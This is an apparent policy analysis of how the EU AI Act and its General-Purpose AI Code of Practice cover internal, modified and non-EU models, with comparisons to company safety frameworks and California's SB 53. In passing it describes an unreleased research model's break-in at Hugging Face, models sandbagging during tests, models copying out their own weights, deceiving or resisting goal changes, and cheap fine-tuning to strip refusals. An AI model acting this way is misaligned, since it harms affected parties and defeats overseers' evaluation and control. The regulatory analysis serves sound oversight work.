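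If a company intends to sell a model, its duties begin well before release, since notification can be due before pre-training and the company has to manage systemic risks throughout development. But on a narrow reading of the Act, a company that trained an identical model with no plan to sell it would have none of these duties unless its plans changed.

Article 2(8) makes this harder to resolve because it exempts research, testing and development activity before a model is on the market. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said the rules cover the models' lifecycle. That is clear enough for models intended for customers, but it doesn't settle whether the rules cover a model that never leaves the company.

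### The argument over unreleased models

Andrš argues in the legal publication Lawfare that the Act can cover models that a company never releases. She considers this question especially important for AI systems that help create their own successors, since companies often use these only internally.

The 虎嗅网 commentary, by contrast, argues that the duties in Chapter V don't cover OpenAI's research model, because they presuppose that a provider has placed the model on the market, and OpenAI built this one for internal use and never meant to release it. The commentary calls this a gap in the law, though it accepts that the law is open to interpretation. It suggests that the Commission could still designate such a model as carrying systemic risk. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and the research exclusion is part of the definition of a general-purpose model. If the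 exclusion applies, the Commission can't designate the model either.

The most detailed case for covering internal models comes from Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and who himself calls the question open. His main argument has three steps:

1. A model on its own only produces outputs. To get useful work from it, a company connects it to tools, files and other software, and the result is an AI system.
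2. Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service when it supplies it for first use to someone else or "for own use in the Union".
3. According to recital 97, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

So if an American developer gives its European staff an internal coding agent, the model inside the agent would come under Chapter V.

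Recital 97 itself weakens the argument. Its sentence on internal processes says that the model duties should "in any case" not apply to purely internal, non-essential use, and this seems to take priority over the sentence in step 3. If so, the argument adds little to what the guidelines already say. The argument also depends on use "in the Union", which a company could avoid by keeping its internal agents away from its European offices. Recitals can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, which limits how far either side can rely on them.

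Pistillo also considers a broader reading of "placing on the market" that would include any use in the developer's own business. He bases it partly on a 2023 EU regulation that defines commercial activity to include a trader's use of goods in its own business. He admits that this reading would remove most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which the Act treats as separate terms.

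His argument from the purpose of the law is more persuasive. The Act's rules for AI systems seem to cover systems that a company uses itself. If the rules for models did not cover internal use, the Act could apply to an internal tool built on a narrow, fairly weak model but not to the company's most capable model. That would be an odd result for a law aimed at systemic risk, though lawmakers may have wanted lighter rules for general-purpose models.

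### When internal work counts as science

Even if the Act covers internal use, Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company both develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might claim this exemption for a model that does AI research. Kwon and Casper cite scholars who warn that firms could avoid the Act by presenting their work as research.

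Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow. Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately, so he looks for the dividing line in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production or improving the production process.

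By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be scientific research, while using a model to make training runs more efficient would be product-oriented. The comparison has limits, because some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and a discovery made with no product in mind may improve next year's model. Even so, a general-purpose model that also does ordinary work for the company would be unlikely to meet a "sole purpose" test.

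This exemption probably matters less for the Hugging Face incident than the exclusion for development work. Testing a model's hacking ability is part of developing it, in the ordinary sense of the word. If the research model had its own pre-training run and OpenAI used it only for such tests, the narrow reading seems better. Andrš's position is much stronger for a model that writes code for commercial products every day.

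The break-in could still support an argument based on people's rights, for example if it exposed personal data from the EU. But recital 97 and the guidelines refer to the internal processes a company uses a model for, and an accident fits that description poorly.

California's SB 53 avoids most of this by expressly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use. An amendment to the AI Act could do the same, but the AI Office would still have to find out about the models, and Kwon and Casper point out that regulators can't reliably tell which systems a company runs internally.

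### When a modifier becomes the provider

Many companies train an existing model further for their own purposes. The European Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

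The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would therefore turn developers who modify large models into providers after much smaller changes than developers who modify small ones.

If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model carries systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not.

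The table shows this calculation for the two example models from earlier. It assumes the modifier trains all the active parameters on H100 chips running at 40% utilisation.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| One third of the original | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| New training tokens needed to reach it | 5.2 trillion | 4.9 trillion |
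| Time needed on 1,000 H100s | About a year | About a month |
| Fallback if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

Whether the original model's training compute is known can determine whether a company counts as a provider. A company that trained DeepSeek-V3 further with 10^23 FLOP would have added only 3% to the original compute, so it would not be a provider. Under the fallback it would be one, because it used three times the limit. The fallback wouldn't apply in this case, because anyone can estimate the original compute from the public figures for active parameters and training tokens.

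Mistral Large 4 poses a more realistic problem, because Mistral doesn't publish the model's token count. A modifier could use the chip figures to estimate about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the limit at 4.3 × 10^24. A modifier that couldn't make an estimate would need to know whether the model carries systemic risk, because the fallback limit is a hundred times higher if it does.

### What the modifier then has to do

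Under recital 109, the duties of a company that modifies a model should cover only the modification. The European Commission applies this limit to the duties in Article 53, so the company documents what it changed and which data it added, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the new data.

A company that made this large a change to Llama 3.1 405B would have additional duties. The Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities because the original did, so the company must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The guidelines don't limit the Article 55 duties to the modification, and it would be hard to test only the changed part of a model. The company could presumably argue in its notification that a model based on one from 2024 is no longer among the most advanced.

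With DeepSeek-V3, the extra duties start later. A modifier who used between 1.1 × 10^24 and 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP of additional training would be the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model. Beyond that, the total would exceed 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission counts the compute used to produce any weights a developer starts from.

None of this applies when the original developer changes its own model, since the Commission treats the result as the same model. When a model is fine-tuned through an API, it may be unclear whether the developer or its customer is making the change. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor, which usually suggests that the developer is making the change.

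### Cheap changes that matter

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. But a modification that uses little compute can still greatly increase risk. For example, training Llama 3.1 405B on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, to make it answer requests it would normally refuse, takes about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 1/500,000 of the one-third threshold. That is 17 hours of work for one H100 at 40% utilisation, although in practice the work would be spread over several chips because the model is too large for one.

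*The EU is asking for feedback on frontier AI regulation*, a forum post about the consultation, raised this problem before the guidelines were final, asking whether fine-tuning could create hidden risks "even at moderate compute scales". Pistillo mentions experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models on narrowly harmful data to study the resulting misalignment. The guidelines do not deal with such cases separately.

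The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that removing a model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk, which would make the person who removed them the provider. But Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) says a significant change "is assumed" above a third. Companies that read the rule this way will probably also assume that they don't become providers below a third, and the Commission has given no example showing otherwise.

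If the modifier isn't the provider, any duties remain with the original developer. The Commission justifies the one-third limit partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk. This implies that the developer should account for smaller changes in its own risk assessment. It can do this fairly well when customers fine-tune the model through its API, because it can inspect the training data or refuse the job. It has far less control after publishing the weights.

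Lowering the compute limit for everyone would be a poor solution, because many companies that only adapt a model to their own documents would then count as providers. A separate test for modifications that remove safeguards or add dangerous capabilities would be better targeted, though harder to apply than a compute limit.

The guidelines also have no rule for when several companies modify a model in turn. If two companies each add 30% of the original compute, 60% more compute has gone into training the final model, but neither company has crossed the limit.

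### Models whose developer excludes the EU

Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a US company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in the EU. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market from that point, and the developer is its provider even if it has never dealt with a European customer.

The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use as part of AI systems meant for the EU. If the app company goes ahead anyway, it becomes the provider of the model as well as of the app. The guidelines don't prescribe wording for the exclusion. A licence clause would presumably be enough, unless the developer offers the same model to Europeans through its own website.

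The rule applies wherever a company is headquartered, so a European company can end up in the same position. For example, a German software firm might obtain a model through its American subsidiary, despite a licence that excludes the EU, and build it into a recruitment tool for German employers. If the developer had supplied the model to the firm on the Union market, the developer would be the provider.

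The German firm would then have to document how someone else trained the model and publish a summary of training data it may never have seen. If the model carried systemic risk, the firm would also have to evaluate it, reduce the risks and protect the weights.

A modifier's Article 53 duties cover only its own changes, but the guidelines set no such limit for a company in the German firm's position. Publicly available weights would not help the firm much, because a model whose licence bars Europeans from using it is unlikely to qualify for the open-source exemption. The firm would probably also be breaching the licence. For most companies, the sensible response to an exclusion clause is to choose another model.

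The rule is fair to a developer that doesn't want to enter the European market, since the developer shouldn't be liable for a customer that ignores its terms. But it places the duties on a company that may be unable to fulfil them. In practice, it will probably work as a ban on using such models in European products.

### The authorised representative

A foreign developer that wants to sell in the EU needs an authorised representative there, and so does anyone outside the EU who becomes a provider by modifying a model.

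Under Article 54, the representative checks that the developer has prepared the technical documentation and met its other duties under Article 53 and, where relevant, Article 55. The representative also keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, and gives the AI Office the information it needs to verify compliance. The AI Office can contact the representative in addition to or instead of the developer, which is useful when the developer has no European office.

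A developer that appoints an authorised representative remains the provider. Article 54 requires the representative to end the arrangement if it believes the developer is breaching its obligations under the Act, and to tell the AI Office immediately that it has done so and why.

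## Meeting the safety duties through the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code explains how a provider can meet the general duties in Article 55. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) divides the work into ten commitments, which begin before the model is finished and continue for as long as it is on the market.

### Writing the framework

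A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce the systemic risks of its models. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release. Because notification can be due before training starts, the company may have to approve the framework before the model exists. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

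The framework sets risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability, and outlines the safeguards the company will need at each. It also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far, which can be given as a range of dates or a probability. If governments or other outsiders have a say in whether a model goes ahead, the framework has to explain how.

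Full evaluations are slow, so the company also chooses points during development to run lighter, often automated tests. These points could be, for example, set amounts of training compute or the moment when more people get access to the model.

Once a model is on the market, the company reviews the framework every 12 months, or sooner if something, such as a serious near miss, gives it reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. In the review, the company has to record each time it broke its own rules, and why.

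The company must also decide who is responsible for what. One way to satisfy the Code is to have a board committee oversee risk management and to assign the monitoring of it to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development.

### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever it thinks of their likelihood:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). The model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack much more harmful.
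- Loss of control. People could lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down the model, for instance because it deceives them or resists changes to its goals.
- Cyber offence. The model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- Harmful manipulation. The model could distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

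The company must then look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues list examples, including discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power. The company decides which of these its model could cause and whether they are systemic. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

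A model's risks also depend on how it is deployed. An agent with access to tools and little human oversight can do things that the same model can't do in a chat window. The European Commission has confirmed that the risk-management duties cover such uses.

### Testing the model

For each risk, the company collects background information, such as incident records and forecasts, and tests the model. It then works out how harm could occur and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical". Allowing labels is understandable for risks with little history, but it makes companies' estimates hard to compare.

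A test that underestimates the model's abilities would justify weak safeguards. Testers must therefore work at least as hard to bring out those abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario would. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. They need access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, as well as enough computing power and time. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

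Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to a model already treated as safe or the company can't find anyone qualified despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the company must allow for the additional uncertainty when it judges the risk. Companies may need this exception fairly often because the field is so young.

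The evaluators can't depend on the company financially or operationally. A testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer would presumably not qualify to test that developer's models.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The tiers in the framework must describe what a model can do, in terms the company can measure. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. For risks outside the four compulsory ones, the company may use other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk.

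The company also needs a safety margin because tests can miss abilities, later improvements can add new ones, and users can find ways around safeguards. It then has to justify why its use of the tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

If a risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the company can't go on developing, using or selling the model until it has dealt with the risk. It may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. The Code thus adds a stopping rule to the duties in Article 55, but lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

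### Safeguards and security

Safety measures can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, and giving access only to vetted customers at first. The company chooses which ones to use, but the measures have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

Security measures protect the weights from theft. The company first sets a "security goal", which names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outside groups not working for a state, which Samwald and colleagues describe as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They must also include insiders, including the AI model itself if it tries to copy its weights elsewhere.

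The Code's minimum list of attackers doesn't name states, though a foreign intelligence service could spend far more than €1 million. A company must also include other attackers it expects, given how capable its models are, so a leading developer would find it hard to justify leaving states out.

An appendix lists the expected security measures, including a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, background checks on staff with access, and isolated environments that keep the model from reaching other systems. A company can replace most of these with alternatives that achieve the same result. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

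### The model report

Before release, the company writes a Safety and Security Model Report. It covers how the model works, the test results, the safeguards and their limits, and a detailed argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see what the model did as well as its score. It also includes any available reports from the outside evaluators.

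The company also has to describe the conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. This may be the most useful part for the AI Office, because it gives the office something specific to check later.

A company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. The office may allow up to 15 more business days if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report straight away. The Code does not require the office to approve the report, so a company can release a model on the day it submits the report. The office may therefore not find a weak argument in the report until the model is in use.

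The company must send an update whenever something seriously undermines its argument for accepting the risks. If the cause is a deliberate change, such as further training or new tools, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it normally sends an update at least every six months.

The public sees much less. A company publishes summaries of its framework and its reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive details.

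### Relief for similar models

Many new models are smaller or cheaper versions of existing ones, and testing each from scratch would waste effort. A company can therefore treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" on a particular risk, compared with a reference model. To do this, the company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must also score no more than negligibly higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and nothing else known about it may suggest a material increase in risk.

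If a model qualifies for a particular risk, the company doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the six-monthly updates also stop. The company still needs a model report, which must explain why the comparison is valid. Each risk is compared separately, so a model could qualify for biological risks and still need the full tests for cyber offence.

A reference model has normally been through the full process. A model released before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 can also qualify without it, as long as the company knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. This exception was a sensible way to start, since no model had yet been through the process. The exception matters less as models improve, because few new flagship models will score as low as one from early 2025.

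### A model that reaches a cyber tier

Suppose a signatory plans a large model and notifies the Commission on 1 February 2027. It has to approve its framework by 1 March. The framework has three tiers for cyber offence:

1. The model helps beginners carry out known attacks.
2. It can break into an ordinary company network without human help.
3. It can do the same to well-defended critical infrastructure.

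To measure tier 2, the company builds 40 simulated networks and gives the model the task of breaking into each one. A model reaches the tier if it breaks into 20 of them, but as a safety margin the company treats it as tier 2 at 16. The framework allows the release of a tier 2 model only if testers who try to get past its safeguards succeed in no more than two of the 40 tasks. The company chooses all these numbers itself and has to justify them in the framework.

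Halfway through reinforcement learning, the model scores 9 on a light test. In September, the company runs the full evaluation on the version without safeguards, and the model scores 17. Outside evaluators give it better tools and more time, and it scores 22. The model has reached tier 2, and because of the margin, the company would have had to conclude this from its own score of 17.

The company can't release the model as it is, but it doesn't have to abandon it. If it postpones the release, its engineers can use the unprotected model in the meantime only if the company can show that the risk of this internal use is acceptable.

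The company adds filters that block requests to attack systems, and limits the model's strongest cyber functions to vetted security firms. It also moves the weights to better-protected servers, since a model that can break into networks is a target for theft. When the company assesses the risk again, the evaluators get past the filters in 6 of the 40 tasks, which is too many. After it retrains the filters, the evaluators get past them in only 1.

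The model now meets the framework's condition for tier 2. If its other risks are also acceptable, the company can finish its report and release the model. The report would include the scores of 17 and 22 and the later results, and would state that a new, widely shared way around the filters would invalidate its argument. If tier 2 had been the framework's highest tier, the company would also have had to add another, because the framework must always include a tier the model has not reached.

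If the company had set tier 2 at 30 networks instead of 20, the same model would have stayed in tier 1, even with a margin of four. The AI Office would have seen both the limit and the scores, but it could not have objected without its own view of what counts as dangerous.

### Monitoring after release

After release, the company keeps looking for signs that its assessment was wrong. It can collect user feedback, pay people who find flaws, watch public forums and known malware, and analyse how customers use the model. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that data on actual use can inform several steps of the risk assessment.

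A company must give independent researchers free access to the most capable version of its model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The company can't take legal action against them for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as they follow basic rules such as not misusing customer data. It normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Without these protections, many companies' terms of use would let them close a critic's account.

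### Reporting serious incidents

The Code turns the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into deadlines that depend on the harm.

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
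| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model contributed to the incident. The first report can be incomplete. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

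If a customer of the company in the example got past the filters and permanently disabled a power utility's control systems, the first report would be due within two days. If engineers could restore the systems, the incident would probably count as a cybersecurity breach, and the report would be due within five days. In either case, the company would have to reconsider whether the argument in its model report still held.

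The break-in at Hugging Face also seems to belong in the five-day category, and OpenAI has signed the Code. But the deadline applies only if the Act covers the unreleased model involved.

Companies may hesitate to report an incident that could lead to a fine, but under the Code, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission has also published a standard reporting form, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates to 4 November 2025.

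### What a signature is worth

The Commission found the Code adequate in August 2025 but noted, according to Digital Policy Alert, that it would still be monitored and might change. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs the Code signals that it intends to follow it. The Commission then focuses on whether the company keeps its commitments.

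The Code states that following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. It also creates no legal obligations, so a company that misses one of the Code's deadlines has presumably broken the law only if it has also breached the Act, for example by reporting an incident with undue delay.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a company that doesn't sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and show how they meet its duties, for example with a gap analysis against the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the office will know less about how the company works.

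A signatory to the Code can withdraw at any time. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, and if it updates the Code, each company decides whether to sign the new version. A binding text would have needed new legislation or a formal Commission act, and either would have been harder to revise as testing methods improve, though a commentary published on Mondaq calls the Code's voluntary status "regrettable in a way".

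### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and two European developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The others are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

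The list had apparently been longer. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a February newsletter, counted 29 signatories. Some may have withdrawn, or the newsletter may have counted differently.

Many of the remaining signatories probably have no model in the upper tier, so the safety chapter doesn't currently affect them. Farrell and Emborg estimate in *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the chapter is relevant to about 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant providers have signed.

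Meta is the most prominent company to have refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta was still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026, and neither DeepSeek nor any other well-known Chinese developer was on it.

xAI's partial signature is the opposite of what one might expect from a company trying to avoid the costliest duties, since the safety chapter is by far the most demanding of the three. xAI said at the time that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

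### Whether providers should set their own limits

The Code's obvious weakness is that a company writes the limits that later determine whether it can sell its product. The company has to justify them, but it knows roughly what its next model will be able to do and can choose tiers to suit. It can also revise the framework later. If a model reaches a tier that would delay its release, the Code does not expressly prevent the company from redefining the tier, though the company would have to record the change and give its reasons.

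One argument for letting companies set their own limits is that nobody yet knows where the limits should be. A regulator that fixed a number for dangerous cyber capability in 2025 would have based it on tests that soon became too easy for newer models. Companies also know the most about their own models. And they aren't entirely free in setting the limits, which must be measurable, include a safety margin and form part of a "state-of-the-art" framework. The Code defines "state-of-the-art" as going beyond best practice.

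This reply is convincing if the AI Office compares the frameworks. With 5 to 15 companies to supervise, it can compare all their cyber tiers and ask the company with the highest limit to justify it. The public can't do the same because it may see only summaries.

Some company frameworks contain "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model without them. If every company relied on such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Digital Magazin reports that the AI Office will accept these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

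### Whether drafting weakened the text

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants contributed to three rounds of consultation, with over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Participants included companies that would have to follow the Code, researchers, rightsholders and campaign groups. Many of the Code's critics believe the companies had too much influence.

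The drafts became less prescriptive. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained key performance indicators meant to show whether a company was keeping each commitment. The third draft dropped them. It had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, compared with 10 in the final chapter.

The loss of the indicators matters more than the number of commitments, since the drafters could merge several commitments into one without removing anything. Many of the final measures depend on the word "appropriate", and without indicators, a company and the AI Office have no agreed way to settle a disagreement about whether a measure is appropriate.

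The third draft also shortened the list of risks that companies had to assess. In March 2025, several lawmakers who had negotiated the Act objected that the draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The final text partly addresses their objection by requiring a company to consider such risks when it draws up its list, but only the four specified risks are certain to be included. For example, a company that concludes its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination doesn't need to set any limits for that risk.

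The final text is still quite demanding in places. It keeps the stopping rule, the outside evaluators and the access for independent researchers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the EU's clearest account so far of how developers should test and secure frontier models, and says the chapter may influence expectations in other countries as a minimum standard.

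### Whether the Code exceeds the Act

Meta complains that the Code goes too far. Article 55 is short and doesn't mention forecasts of future capabilities, free access for researchers or a risk executive who is independent of product development. A company could reasonably feel that signing the Code would commit it to more than the legislature passed.

The European Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations" or extend existing ones. This is formally correct, because a company can decline to sign and comply in another way. But the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code, so the Code also influences what the Commission expects from them. A company that leaves out the forecasts the Code calls for will probably have to explain why it doesn't need them.

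The AI Office needs some benchmark, though, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the office has to judge whether each company has done enough. Without the Code, it would judge case by case, and companies would learn the standard only when the office told them they had missed it. Meta's objection that the Code creates legal uncertainty therefore seems weak, since a company that hasn't signed has less certainty than one that has.

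The objection to additional duties is stronger for some measures than for others. The stopping rule follows fairly naturally from a duty to mitigate risk, because releasing a model with unacceptable risks would hardly count as mitigation. A duty to give outside researchers free access to a version with few safeguards is harder to derive from Article 55. A non-signatory that had independent experts test its model thoroughly before release would have a good case that it had met the Act's requirements without giving such access.

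## Fitting the Code to company safety frameworks and American law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own safety policies before the Code existed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such policies became a foundation for both the EU's rules and the American state laws on frontier AI. A company can use much of the same testing and paperwork for all of them. The hardest conflict arises when a company can't make a model safe enough, because its own policy may let it continue where the Code requires it to stop.

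### The companies' own frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four capability thresholds. The first covers models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers misaligned AI systems, which act against their developers' intentions, in positions where sabotage could make a catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers models that could automate research, especially AI research.

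The policy has no threshold for cyber offence or harmful manipulation, two of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess. Anthropic doesn't present the policy as meeting every legal requirement, and it uses separate documents to address legal duties that go beyond it. One is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic describes as covering California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a plan for the California law, and that the plan does cover cyberattacks.

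OpenAI also separates its voluntary policy from its legal one. The voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the framework California requires and the public summary of OpenAI's EU framework. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI planned a revision, but the company doesn't appear to have published one.

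Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, addresses severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", the same term the Act uses. A review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that the new version raises the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The Code also requires companies to plan for both. But the review describes the governance section as thin, with little accountability to anyone outside the company. Google DeepMind involves external parties "where required or appropriate", so the Code determines when it must involve them in Europe.

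Some developers have little to reuse when complying with the Code. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared company frameworks with the Code. It lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

### What American law requires

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report with a summary of its risk assessments. It must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The law also protects whistleblowers.

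SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with CBRN weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A model that helped a hostile government manipulate an election would be a clear concern under the Code but probably not under the law.

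California lets each company decide how to assess these risks and how much risk to accept. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, praises this flexibility. But the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including when the developer fails to follow its own published framework.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 will apply from 1 January 2027. The amended New York law largely follows California's in requiring a framework, transparency reports and incident reporting, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident. SB 315 also imposes transparency and safety duties on large frontier developers.

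The federal government has added only a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta had earlier refused to sign the Code. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor and committee resemble the Code's provisions on outside evaluation and board oversight, so a company that signed both could probably use some of the same staff and procedures for each. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

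The table compares the Code with two company frameworks and the California law, on which New York modelled its amended Act.

| | The Code | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation, and others the company identifies | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | The Code's four compulsory risks | Catastrophic risks only |
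| Who sets the limit | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Duty to stop | Yes, if a risk is unacceptable | Only in certain competitive situations | No deployment above acceptable risk | Only if the company's framework contains one |
| Outside review | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on the most capable models | Optional | The company describes how it uses outside assessors |
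| Publication | Summaries, where necessary | The policy, and risk reports every three to six months | The framework, and details of assessments at launch | The framework and transparency reports |
| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days | Left to separate legal documents | Within whatever deadline the law sets | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

### Reusing the EU documents

A company that has written a framework for the Code has already written most of what California's SB 53 requires in one. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has drafted an example of a single framework for both. It marks which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. The last group includes best practices, because under the Code these are a minimum that a framework should exceed.

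OpenAI, for example, combines the two sets of rules in its definition of loss of control. It takes the Code's definition and adds, from the California law, conduct by the model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

A company can also use one model report for both the EU and California. OpenAI records its risk assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report for the EU and treats the same report as its transparency report under SB 53. Because the AI Office gets more detail than the public, a company would normally write the full EU version first, then remove what it wants to keep confidential from the public version. California allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, but the company has to explain them.

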